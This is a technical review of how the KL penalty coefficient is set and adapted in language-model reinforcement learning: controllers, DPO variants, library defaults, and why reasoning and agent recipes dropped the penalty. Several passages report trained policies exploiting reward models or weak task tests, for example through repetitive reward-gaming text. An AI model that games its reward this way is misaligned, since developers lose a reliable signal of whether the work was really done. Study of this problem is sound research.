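A corridor replaces a single KL target with a range. In the strict version, β changes only when KL leaves the range, as in PPO's rule for step KL, so the policy may settle anywhere inside it. Zhou describes a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20, but the published rule adjusts β whenever KL differs from the midpoint. The rule therefore targets a KL of 0.15, and the corridor is the variation Zhou considers acceptable.

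Some of Zhou's results come from a stage in which Pixelis continued to learn from unlabeled test questions, using agreement among its own answers as the reward. Over 8,000 updates, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%, with a median KL of about 0.16 and a 95th percentile of about 0.19. Without KL control, the divergence exceeded 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. Because the comparison was with no KL control, it supports using a penalty but can't show that adjusting β is better than fixing it.

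The reference model in this stage was a moving average of the policy, lagging about 100 updates behind. KL from this reference measures how fast the policy is moving rather than how far it has gone, so the policy could still drift a long way over 8,000 updates, about 80 times the lag. Zhou also states a limit of 0.2 on divergence from the frozen fine-tuned model, which would cap the total distance, but the published loss for this stage contains only the penalty against the moving average. If the policy stops changing, the reference catches up and KL falls toward zero. The controller then weakens the penalty to bring KL back up to its target, which encourages the policy to move again.

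Other methods keep the reference fixed for a while and then replace it with the current policy. If training reaches the best policy each time, the tilted-reference formula gives the exact effect. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β). The second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, for a total of exp(2r/β), the same as a single run with half the coefficient. After k rounds, the policy is the same as after a single run with a coefficient of β/k.

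In the Gaussian case with σ = 1 and β = 1, each round ends only 0.5 nats from its own reference, but after four rounds the policy is 8 nats from the original model, the same as after a single run with β = 0.25. Resetting the reference effectively lowers β in steps, and the KL logged in each round doesn't show the total. Resetting may still help training because each round requires a smaller change, but a developer who wants to limit total divergence must also measure KL from the original model.

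### A separate coefficient for each response

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, adjust the penalty according to how good each response is. Their method, ADRPO, replaces β with

β₀ − A,

where A is the response's advantage. A response that scores above average gets a weaker penalty, so the policy can move further toward it. One that scores below average gets a stronger penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

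ADRPO doesn't measure the total divergence or hold it at a target. Advantages average about zero among responses to the same prompt, so the average coefficient is still roughly β₀, and ADRPO has the same main uncertainty as a fixed coefficient. The formula can also reverse the penalty when an advantage exceeds β₀. If β₀ is 1 and advantages range from −0.5 to 0.5, the coefficient stays between 0.5 and 1.5. If β₀ is 0.1, a response with an advantage of 0.5 has a coefficient of −0.4, and training rewards divergence from the reference model on that response. Fan and colleagues clip advantages to a chosen range, but this prevents the reversal only if the upper limit is no greater than β₀.

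The most detailed ADRPO experiments used image generators and a different measure of distance, Wasserstein-2. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with ADRPO did better than models with 4.8 and 12 billion parameters at tasks such as giving each object in a picture the right attributes. ADRPO changed the earlier method it built on by making the penalty depend on the advantage, but it also replaced non-negative reward weights with advantages, so that training discouraged poor images. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive penalty.

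For language models, Fan and colleagues add ADRPO to GRPO by changing only the coefficient, which is a cleaner test. They report that ADRPO escaped local optima where GRPO with a fixed coefficient remained, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio on audio reasoning. The comparison with GRPO is direct evidence about the penalty, provided that both methods' coefficients were tuned equally thoroughly. Outperforming the commercial models is weak evidence, because those systems differ in many other ways.

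### Changing β in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated responses. It rearranges the tilted-reference formula to express the reward as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared, so the model's predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response w to the rejected response l is

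1 / (1 + exp(−β·M)), with M = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)).

Training adjusts the policy to make these predictions match people's choices. Here β affects both how fast the policy changes and where it ends up. If people prefer w 73% of the time, β·M must reach 1, which takes a margin M of 10 nats at β = 0.1 but only 2 nats at β = 0.5. A higher β therefore moves the policy less in the end. But each pair's gradient is scaled by β/(1 + exp(β·M)), which starts at β/2, so a higher β also makes gradients larger early on. At β = 0.1, raising β increases this factor until the margin reaches about 13 nats. A controller that raises β to reduce divergence may therefore increase it at first.

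Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, compares three policies: the current one and estimates of the policies that a slightly lower and a slightly higher β would have produced. These estimates need no extra training, because they come from moving the current model's token scores slightly away from the reference model's or slightly toward them. The rule then has three cases:

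- If the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's rises steadily as β falls, the pair uses β/(1 + ε).
- If it rises steadily as β increases, the pair uses β/(1 − ε).
- Otherwise the pair keeps the current β.

The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update. The rule lowers the penalty on pairs where moving further from the reference model would better separate the two responses. It has no KL target and does not adjust β in response to measured KL, despite the word "control" in the paper's title.

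On three chatbot benchmarks, ε-DPO outperformed most of the other methods that train directly on preferences. A second experiment, using dialogue data and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, is more informative about adaptation because Lee and colleagues trained each method with several values of β and examined win rate together with KL. A method is then less likely to look better only because its single β was well chosen. They found that ε-DPO achieved a better trade-off than TR-DPO, which periodically resets the reference model. They attribute this to TR-DPO resetting on a fixed schedule regardless of the state of training, which can add divergence without improving the responses. They also report better results for ε-DPO than for β-DPO, an earlier method that sets one β for each batch from the margins between chosen and rejected responses.

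DualLoop-DPO, from Chai (2026), *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, does have a KL target, set at 0.04. It adjusts the coefficient with two loops. The slow loop multiplies a base coefficient by exp(0.01·e), where e is again the relative gap between measured and target KL. It smooths the measured KL, makes no adjustment for gaps of less than 10%, and keeps the base coefficient between 0.05 and 2. The fast loop then multiplies the base by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch, so at H = 0.5 the coefficient is three times the base.

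Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 preference pairs for 120 updates. Two other language models, used as judges, rated DualLoop-DPO above a fixed β in 86.3% of comparisons and above an annealed β, which changes on a preset schedule, in 86.0%. These figures give no evidence that annealing alone improved on a fixed β. An annealed β also has the same scale problem as a fixed one. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the divergence of the best policy from 2 to 8 nats when σ is 1, but from 8 to 32 nats when σ is 2.

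Against β-DPO and ε-DPO, one judge preferred DualLoop-DPO 91% of the time and the other 64%, so the size of any advantage is uncertain. DualLoop-DPO also won 86% of direct comparisons with the fixed-β model, which is harder to explain because the two did about equally well against the starting model. The fixed-β model beat the starting model in 92% of cases according to one judge and 84% according to the other, on 50 prompts, and DualLoop-DPO beat it in 87% of cases on 200 prompts. Preferences need not be consistent across such comparisons, but the direct result alone is weak evidence of a large improvement.

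The experiments also do not show that controlling KL was responsible. Chai removed the smoothing, the fast loop, the limits on β and the tolerance around the target one at a time, but never the whole slow loop. Without smoothing, the win rate fell from 86% to 78%, and without the fast loop it fell to 80%. The paper also says that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift, yet the slow loop responds to drift by raising β. In a run of 120 updates, when margins are probably still small, raising β could increase the drift it is supposed to correct.

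Extra tuning could also explain the improvement. Chai tuned the controller on the same dataset used for the main comparison and ran every method with a single random seed. The search for a fixed coefficient covered only 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the highest value performed best, so the best fixed β may have been higher still. DualLoop-DPO could reach higher values because its fast loop raises β from a base of 0.1 to 0.3 when H is 0.5. Runs with β fixed at 0.3 and 0.5 would help show whether the improvement came from adapting β or from using a larger value.

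## How do practitioners choose the coefficient or the target?

Theory gives little guidance on which β or KL target to use, so many practitioners start from a training library's default. But libraries differ in how they average KL and count updates, so the same settings can produce a strong penalty in one library and almost none in another.

### The horizon formula

In the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, each update multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e, where e is the relative gap between measured and target KL, clipped to ±0.2. The code that OpenAI released replaces the constant 0.1 with a ratio:

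new β = β · (1 + e · n / horizon),

where n is the number of episodes (sampled responses) in the batch. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes a close reproduction of this code, gives the settings for the style tasks as an initial β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000. With batches of 1,024 episodes, n/horizon is 0.10, which matches the constant in the paper.

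Suppose the measured KL is 9 nats, 50% above the target, so clipping reduces e to 0.2. A batch of 1,024 episodes then raises β from 0.15 to 0.1531, while a batch of 128 raises it only to 0.1504. But the smaller batches allow eight updates for every one with the larger batches, so β takes about 35,000 episodes to double in both cases. The horizon therefore determines how fast β can change per episode, whatever the batch size. Over one horizon of 10,000 episodes, β can rise by at most 22% or fall by at most 18%.

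The code and the paper give different targets for the sentiment task. Hugging Face lists 6 nats for both style tasks, whereas Ziegler and colleagues reported 10 for sentiment. Hugging Face also describes the measured KL in the rule as the divergence from the previous policy, which would be step KL, whereas PyTorch describes it for *AdaptiveKLController* as the divergence from the initial policy, which matches the original paper.

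### Defaults in the main libraries

Several open-source libraries copied the rule. RL4LMs keeps the paper's constant of 0.1 but has no horizon, so how fast β changes per episode depends on the batch size. It leaves β fixed unless the user supplies a target. TRL, Hugging Face's library, made adaptive control the default. Version 0.11.4, documented in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, starts β at 0.2 and otherwise uses OpenAI's numbers. Hugging Face credits OpenAI's later summarization project there as the main inspiration, but Stiennon and colleagues used a fixed β in that project, so the controller settings probably came from the 2019 code.

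Three other libraries include the same formula but do not turn it on by default. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* offers an adaptive and a fixed controller, and neither class has default values. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils* uses a fixed β of 0.1 unless the user adds a controller. In verl's *Config Explanation*, the penalty in the reward is off by default, and turning it on gives a fixed coefficient unless the user also changes the controller type.

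| Code | Default behavior | Initial β | Target | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's style tasks, 2019 | Adaptive | 0.15 | 6 | 10,000 |
| RL4LMs | Fixed | Chosen by the user | None | None (constant of 0.1) |
| TRL 0.11.4 | Adaptive | 0.2 | 6 | 10,000 |
| TorchRL | Fixed | 0.1 | None | None |
| LightRFT | Chosen by the user | None in the class | None in the class | None in the class |
| verl | No penalty in the reward | 0.005 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
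| TRL in 2026 | Fixed | 0.05 | None | None |

verl's documentation gives the coefficient as 0.005 in its sample configuration but 0.001 in the explanation below it. Setting names can also cause mistakes because the same name means different things in different libraries. In verl, "target_kl" is the controller's target for reference KL. In TRL 0.11.4, the controller's target is called "target", and "target_kl" is a threshold for ending the optimization of a batch early.

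The controller in verl adjusts the weight of the KL penalty only when the penalty is in the reward. But verl's tuning advice for GRPO is to put the penalty in the loss, where its weight is constant. Developers who follow this advice never use the controller, so the spread of GRPO probably contributed to the decline of adaptive control.

### Copied numbers can change meaning

OpenAI's target of 6 nats applied to a whole continuation of 24 tokens, an average of 0.25 nats per token. TorchRL averages the log-ratio over tokens before comparing it with the target. A developer who copied the 6 into TorchRL would allow 6 nats per token, or 300 nats over the default maximum of 50 tokens. Measured KL would almost always be below that target, so the controller would keep lowering β.

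It would do so extremely slowly if the developer had also copied the horizon. In TorchRL's code, n is the number of KL values collected since the last update, and each batch contributes one value. With one batch per update, n is 1, so β changes by at most 0.002% per update and needs about 35,000 updates, not 35,000 episodes, to double or halve. The two mistakes partly hide each other, because the target is far too loose but β hardly moves, so the run behaves as if β were fixed.

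TorchRL's average also counts the empty positions after a response ends as zeros. If every response diverges by 0.2 nats per token but stops halfway through the allowed length, the controller receives a value of 0.1. A policy that learns to write shorter responses therefore appears to move closer to the reference model.

It is also unclear whether verl's default target of 0.1 applies per token or per response. A target of 0.1 nats per token would be about 51 nats over a 512-token response, the maximum length in the sample configuration. A target of 0.1 nats for the whole response would permit almost no change in the policy. Practitioners therefore need to know how the code averages KL and what it counts as a step before choosing a target or horizon.

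### How defaults spread

According to the release notes, *Major and breaking changes*, Hugging Face removed TRL's old PPO trainer and gave its name to a newer version, PPOv2. This also removed the adaptive controller. Hugging Face said it wanted to make its trainers more consistent, and did not present the change as a judgment on adaptive control. The current version of *PPO Trainer*, now in the library's experimental section, has a fixed β of 0.05 and no target or horizon.

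The new trainer follows a later reproduction of the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues, so the new value probably comes from the 0.05 they used for their main runs. Hugging Face tested the trainer on a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the resulting model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. This shows that 0.05 can work on that task, but not that it works better than 0.02 or 0.1.

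Lambert says that open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, also uses a fixed β of 0.05. But it applies the penalty in the loss, whereas TRL's PPO trainer subtracts it from the reward. The same β can restrain a policy more or less depending on the estimator, algorithm and reward scale.

A coefficient of 0.001 appears in several libraries for GRPO. It is verl's default weight for a KL penalty in the loss, and siiRL's *Config Explanation* lists the same value with the same comment, "for grpo". verl-omni's *Config Explanation* also lists it for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise rather than choosing tokens, although the penalty is off by default there. The matching names and comments suggest copying, but the files don't record where the value came from.

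Defaults also reach people who never use the original library directly. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* reports 3 million monthly downloads of TRL and explains that projects such as Unsloth and Axolotl build directly on its trainers, so a changed default immediately affects their users too. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* makes some copied settings easier to trace by translating them from research papers into TRL's format and noting the section each came from. Readers can then check whether the original experiment resembles their own.

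### What a coefficient costs

The KL penalty subtracts β from the objective for each nat of divergence, so one unit of reward offsets 5 nats at β = 0.2, 20 nats at 0.05, 100 nats at 0.01 and 1,000 nats at 0.001. A developer who knows roughly how much the reward differs between good and bad responses can use these figures to rule out values of β that are far too high or too low.

The figures also help explain how values as different as 0.05 and 0.001 can both work with verifiable rewards. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. By the tilted-reference formula, the best policy is right more than 99.99% of the time at either value of β. Both policies are about 2.3 nats from the reference model, which is the minimum distance needed to always be right. The penalty subtracts 0.12 from the reward at β = 0.05 and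 0.002 at β = 0.001, too little in either case to make a wrong answer worthwhile.

If training also changes the model's style by 100 nats without making its answers more accurate, the penalty is 5 points at β = 0.05 but only 0.1 points at β = 0.001, so the lower coefficient protects the model's other habits much less. GRPO weakens both penalties further, relative to the reward, when it divides rewards by their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward gap between right and wrong answers.

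### Checking the KL curve for bugs

Practitioners first look at how KL changes during training, because tuning β is of little use if the software calculates or applies the penalty incorrectly. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. But a rising KL alone is not a bad sign. Lambert describes a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that trained without a penalty for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed while its KL rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers healthy.

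Hugging Face found two faults that showed up in KL measurements, one of which concerned the sampling temperature. OpenAI's code samples tokens at a temperature of 0.7 and applies the same temperature when calculating their probabilities. When Hugging Face left the temperature out of the probability calculation in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

The second fault was harder to spot and came from Adam, an optimizer often used in training. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow add this constant at different points in the calculation, so with the same nominal setting, PyTorch's version makes larger updates early in training. After the first two epochs, step KL was 0.0024 nats with PyTorch's version and 0.0004 with OpenAI's original TensorFlow version,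 and the largest probability ratios were 1.81 and 1.23, respectively. A TensorFlow-style Adam written in PyTorch brought both measurements close to the original values.

The optimizer difference had little effect on the final performance of the smallest GPT-2 model, but the largest, GPT-2 XL, showed sharp spikes in reference KL. One sentiment run reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target. The controller changes β too slowly to prevent such a spike. Correcting the optimizer addressed the cause of the spikes, which a higher initial β might have hidden.

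A KL curve that stays clearly below zero is also a warning, because the software is probably sampling from one distribution and calculating probabilities for another. The sign of the KL term needs checking too. The worked example from Hugging Face adds β times the log-ratio to the reward instead of subtracting it, so copying the formula literally would reward divergence.

### Sweeps and discarded runs

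Once the measurements are reliable, a developer can train models with several values of β and plot each one's reward on new prompts against its final KL. A reasonable choice is the point beyond which more KL adds little reward. Checkpoints from a single run can provide a similar plot with less compute, because KL usually grows during training. The result applies only to that setup, since the best KL also depends on the preference data used to train the reward model.

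Noise can make such plots hard to read. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm, KLQ. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on summarization and dialogue with a range of coefficients. Reward did not rise steadily with KL for either algorithm, which they attributed to noise in training. If each coefficient has only one run, the value that looks best may have had a lucky seed.

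Each run took about five hours on four A100 processors, so a sweep of five coefficients with three seeds each would need 300 processor-hours, even for such small models. Brown and colleagues had too little compute to repeat many runs, and they took most other settings from the defaults in TRL. Shared defaults can favor the older method in a comparison. Brown and colleagues point out that earlier developers had tuned TRL's defaults for PPO, so KLQ might improve with its own tuning.

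The same experiment suggests that reward and KL do not capture everything a developer cares about. The two algorithms had similar curves, but GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every coefficient tested. The comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, so the size of the preference is uncertain. The result is still a reason to read or independently judge some responses before choosing a model from the plot.

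de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, combined a search with a cutoff. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write in several styles at once, such as negative and informal. They used TRL's adaptive controller, searched over initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, and discarded any run whose final KL was above 20. In their experience, larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

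The initial β is worth searching over in a short run, even with a controller, because with TRL's default horizon β can change by a factor of at most about 4.5 in 75,000 episodes. The controller also failed to hold KL down in the discarded runs, which ended at more than three times the target if de Langis and colleagues kept TRL's default of 6.

A cutoff of this kind is a divergence budget applied after training. It removes suspicious models but doesn't make the next run more reliable. Researchers who use one should also report how many runs they discarded, because an average over the remaining runs overstates how well the method usually works.

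### Published values and the reasons for them

The table below separates values that researchers reported for their experiments from a default in code. A default applies unless the user changes it, so it does not establish which setting produced a particular model.

| Work | Year | Fixed β or target | Basis | KL reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 2019 | Targets of 6 and 10 nats per continuation | Paper (code has 6 for both) | Target values |
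| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Fixed β of 0.05 | Paper | 19 nats per summary for one policy at this β |
| de Langis and colleagues | 2024 | Adaptive, initial β from 0.2 to 0.4 | Paper | At most 20 in the runs they kept |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 2026 | Target of 0.15 | Paper | Close to the target |
| Zhou | 2026 | Target of 0.15 nats per token | Paper | Median of about 0.16 in one stage |
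| Self-RedTeam | 2026 | Fixed β of 0.01 | Paper | None given with β |
| open-instruct | 2026 | Fixed β of 0.05 | Code default | Does not apply |

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trains one model both to write prompts that provoke harmful responses and to answer such prompts safely. The description of the training settings gives β as 0.01 without a reason. At that value, one unit of reward offsets the penalty on 100 nats of KL divergence, or about 0.05 nats per token over the maximum response length of 2,048 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that training for the self-play reward could make ordinary conversation worse, so the KL penalty was evidently not enough by itself to preserve its quality. They offered extra supervised training as a remedy.

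Some researchers explain their choice of value, but their reasons vary in strength. Hollinsworth and colleagues took their target of 0.15 from the range in an earlier study, which makes the two studies easier to compare but doesn't show that 0.15 is the best target. De Langis and colleagues based their cutoff of 20 on their experience of failed runs. The verl advice is to start near 0.001, on the grounds that larger values reduce exploration as well as reward exploitation. This describes the tradeoff but doesn't show that 0.001 is the right balance.

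Some recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents avoid the choice by setting β to zero. For developers who keep the penalty, a published coefficient is most useful when it is reported with the reward scale, the KL estimator, the typical response length and the final KL. Without these, another team can copy the coefficient but can't tell whether it constrains their own model to the same degree.

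## Why did reasoning and agent training drop the reference penalty, and what replaced it?

Developers adopted the reference penalty largely to protect learned reward models from exploitation, and many dropped it once automatic checks replaced those models. Several reasoning recipes from 2025 set β to zero, as did several agent recipes from 2026. The agent recipes also needed new limits on step KL because long runs kept collapsing. In these runs, the reward rose for a few hundred updates, then fell and did not recover.

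### From GRPO's penalty to β = 0

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, with a learned reward model and a KL coefficient β of 0.04. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained directly from a pretrained one, DeepSeek scored answers with fixed rules and cut β to 0.001. Two papers from 2025 then removed the penalty. In DAPO, a recipe for mathematical reasoning, Yu and colleagues argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* added that a rule-based check stays valid however far the policy moves, and that training without a reference model saves memory and computation.

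The argument about distance is strongest for long responses, because a coefficient that is mild for a 50-token summary can be severe for a long proof. At β = 0.04, one point of reward offsets 25 nats of KL divergence. Over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, that is 0.0025 nats per token, which leaves little room to change how the model reasons throughout. At β = 0.001, one point offsets 1,000 nats, or 0.1 nats per token.

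Without the reference penalty, training doesn't need a frozen copy of the model, which saves more memory as models grow. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3* (2026) describes one with 2.8 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of K3 would take 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill 70 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The copy would also have to process every response the policy generates.

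Whether a check leaves less to exploit than a reward model depends on how thorough the check is. For *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated about 14,600 tasks for command-line agents. They later reviewed the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, which flagged 76% as having tests too weak to confirm that the agent had done the whole job. A policy can exploit such gaps much as it exploits flaws in a reward model.

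Lambert adds that even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model because the policy learns from its own responses. In one study that Lambert cites, models learned to navigate streets using directions such as "north" and were then tested on "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. This tendency makes a penalty less necessary, but it does not limit how far the policy can move from the starting model.

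### The agent recipes of 2026

For its open model GLM-5, the Chinese company Z.ai removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", according to Lambert. Lambert also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy.

That description needs a qualification for the earlier Kimi models, which did penalize divergence from a recent policy. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, study the method used for Kimi k1.5 and K2. In the notation of Jiaqi (2025), in *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*, a set of notes on the derivation, each round starts from the current policy π_i and maximizes

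E[r] − τ · KL(π‖π_i).

This has the form of the reference penalty, with τ in place of β, but the comparison model is replaced every round, so the penalty limits step KL. The best policy is again a tilted reference, which means that

τ · log( π(y|x) / π_i(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − τ · log Z(x).

Training adjusts π to minimize the squared error between the two sides. Z(x) is hard to estimate from a few responses, so the practical version replaces τ · log Z(x) with the average reward of those responses. As the title of Xu's paper indicates, this shortcut adds a restraint of its own.

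Using the average reward in place of τ · log Z can change the result a lot when correct answers are rare. Suppose the current policy is right 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and τ is 0.2. The exact solution raises the success rate to 94%, as in the earlier example with answers A and B. With the average reward, the best fit raises it to only about 57%.

Ivison and colleagues used no KL penalty in their final recipe, which trained Qwen models to complete terminal tasks with up to 64 tool calls each. The 9-billion-parameter version gained about 12 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of such tasks. Its scores also rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on a software repair benchmark and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics, so training without a penalty did not damage these related skills. The tests did not cover ordinary conversation or refusals of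 harmful requests, where a reference penalty might have preserved more of the original model's behavior.

### The case for keeping a penalty

Ivison and colleagues also tried a small KL penalty, which made collapses less severe but led to lower reward than training without one. They report this in a single sentence, with no coefficient or curves, so the size of the tradeoff is unknown. A penalty may also look worse in a run of 500 steps than in a longer one, where avoiding a collapse matters more.

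The best strength for the KL penalty probably depends on the subject. According to DeepSeek's V3.2 report, a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in areas such as mathematics, while other areas benefit from stronger regularization. This makes sense because mathematics answers can be checked, whereas much of what makes a conversation good cannot, so the reference model has information about conversation that the reward lacks.

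Some developers keep the penalty but reset the reference model. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia recipe for runs of more than 2,000 steps, also resets its reference periodically, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the loss and progress stalls. Its developers argue that removing the penalty makes more sense for a raw pretrained model than for one that already reasons well, because the latter has more reasoning ability to lose.

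Each reset weakens the penalty over the run as a whole. A 10,000-step run with a reset every 400 steps has 25 rounds, so if each round reached its best policy, a β of 0.001 would act like 0.001/25, or 0.00004. With resets, the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes.

Forgetting is another reason to limit total divergence, or at least to measure it. Lambert cites *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models lost more of their earlier skills as KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task, increased. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The finding helps explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it also implies that a model will lose earlier skills if it drifts far enough from the reference.

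### Sampler mismatch

Large training systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. Ivison and colleagues, for example, generated text with vLLM, which is built for speed, and trained with Hugging Face's software. The two programs round numbers and order operations differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. Because of this difference, called sampler mismatch, the data never come from exactly the policy that the trainer is updating.

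The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A small rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through, which makes the probabilities differ much more. Ant Group (2026) reports that the mismatch becomes more serious when training large mixture-of-experts models.

Small errors accumulate more over long agent runs. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token. Over 100 tokens, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two probabilities for a whole response usually agree to within about 10%. Over 65,536 tokens, the longest response that Ivison and colleagues allowed, the standard deviation is 2.6, which corresponds to a factor of 13 between the two probabilities. Over the million-token agent runs described for Kimi K3, it would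 be 10, which corresponds to a factor of 22,000. Most algorithms correct for the difference one token at a time, which doesn't remove the accumulated difference.

Asynchronous training adds a second source of difference. An agent may wait minutes for a command to finish, and stopping every processor until the slowest agent is done would waste most of the hardware. So developers keep updating the policy while agents work, which means the responses come from older weights. Ivison and colleagues let generation lag by up to four steps. In some systems, an agent can begin a task under one set of weights and finish it under another.

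In pilot experiments with terminal agents, instability increased after 10 assistant turns and did not appear in training with fewer than 5. More turns also mean more tokens and more delay, so the experiments do not show which of these causes the instability. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision greatly reduced the largest gaps between the two programs for Qwen 3.5, but the older Qwen 3 had no such large gaps even without this change. Lambert concludes that drift from the sampler, rather than from the initial model, now limits agent training. A reference penalty addresses this drift only indirectly, by slowing changes to the policy.

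### Why probability ratios mislead for rare tokens

PPO and GRPO already limit step KL through clipping, but *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping suits language models badly. Let μ be the distribution that generated the text and r = π/μ the probability ratio. Total variation, the quantity in the original trust-region proof, is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from μ. Clipping uses |r − 1| for only the one token that was drawn, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

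If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10, even though the sampler draws the token only about once in 10,000 times and the change moves only 0.0009 of the total probability. The table compares clipping the ratio at 0.8 and 1.2 with limiting the absolute change in probability to 0.1. "Stops" means the token no longer adds to the gradient.

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Absolute change | Clipping | Limit of 0.1 |
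|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 | Stops | Continues |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | Stops | Continues |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.12 | Stops | Stops |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Continues | Stops |

The last change moves about 200 times as much probability as the first, but clipping stops only the first. Sampler mismatch makes this worse. If one program gives a rare token a probability of 0.0001 and the other gives it 0.00013, the ratio is already 1.3 before any training.

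DAPO had eased the problem by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with 1% probability can then rise to 1.28% in one round instead of 1.2%, which is still very little. To test the effect of clipping, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with no clipping on tokens below 10% probability, and it learned considerably faster. Removing both limits worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit gave little benefit, while removing only the lower limit made early learning even faster, but the policy later lost its variety and its reward dropped.

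### DPPO's mask

Qi and colleagues call their replacement Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, or DPPO. It multiplies each token's term in the objective, r · A, by a mask that is either 0 or 1. The mask is 0 when two conditions hold:

- The divergence D between μ and π at that position is above a threshold δ.
- The update would push the token's probability further from μ, because the advantage is positive and r is above 1, or negative and r is below 1.

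Replacing D with |r − 1| gives PPO's clipping, so the two methods differ only in their test for whether a policy has moved too far. Both allow updates that move a probability back toward the sampler's.

Computing D over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single alternative. Total variation then reduces to |μ(y) − π(y)|. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes this as limiting the absolute shift in the sampled token's probability, whereas PPO limits the relative shift.

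Like clipping, this version misses changes among the tokens that were not sampled. In the earlier example with three actions, the simplified measure is zero, although the true total variation is 0.3. A richer version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately and would detect this change. Qi and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well in training, so such changes may be uncommon.

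The theory motivates DPPO but provides no useful guarantee. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of T tokens, Qi and colleagues prove that the surrogate overstates the improvement by at most 2T(T−1) times the square of the largest total variation at any position. With 2,000 tokens and a total variation of 0.1, this bound is about 80,000, but the reward can improve by at most 1. Their second bound uses average divergence and grows more slowly with length, but it is also informative only for very small policy changes. The case for DPPO therefore depends on experiments, as it did for TRPO.

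### What causes the collapse

In one of these experiments, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so any stable method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at learning rates around one millionth, and the mismatch between the two programs grew as they collapsed. DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached nearly perfect scores. A small learning rate did not prevent collapse here, although it had provided much of the protection of a trust region for simulated robots.

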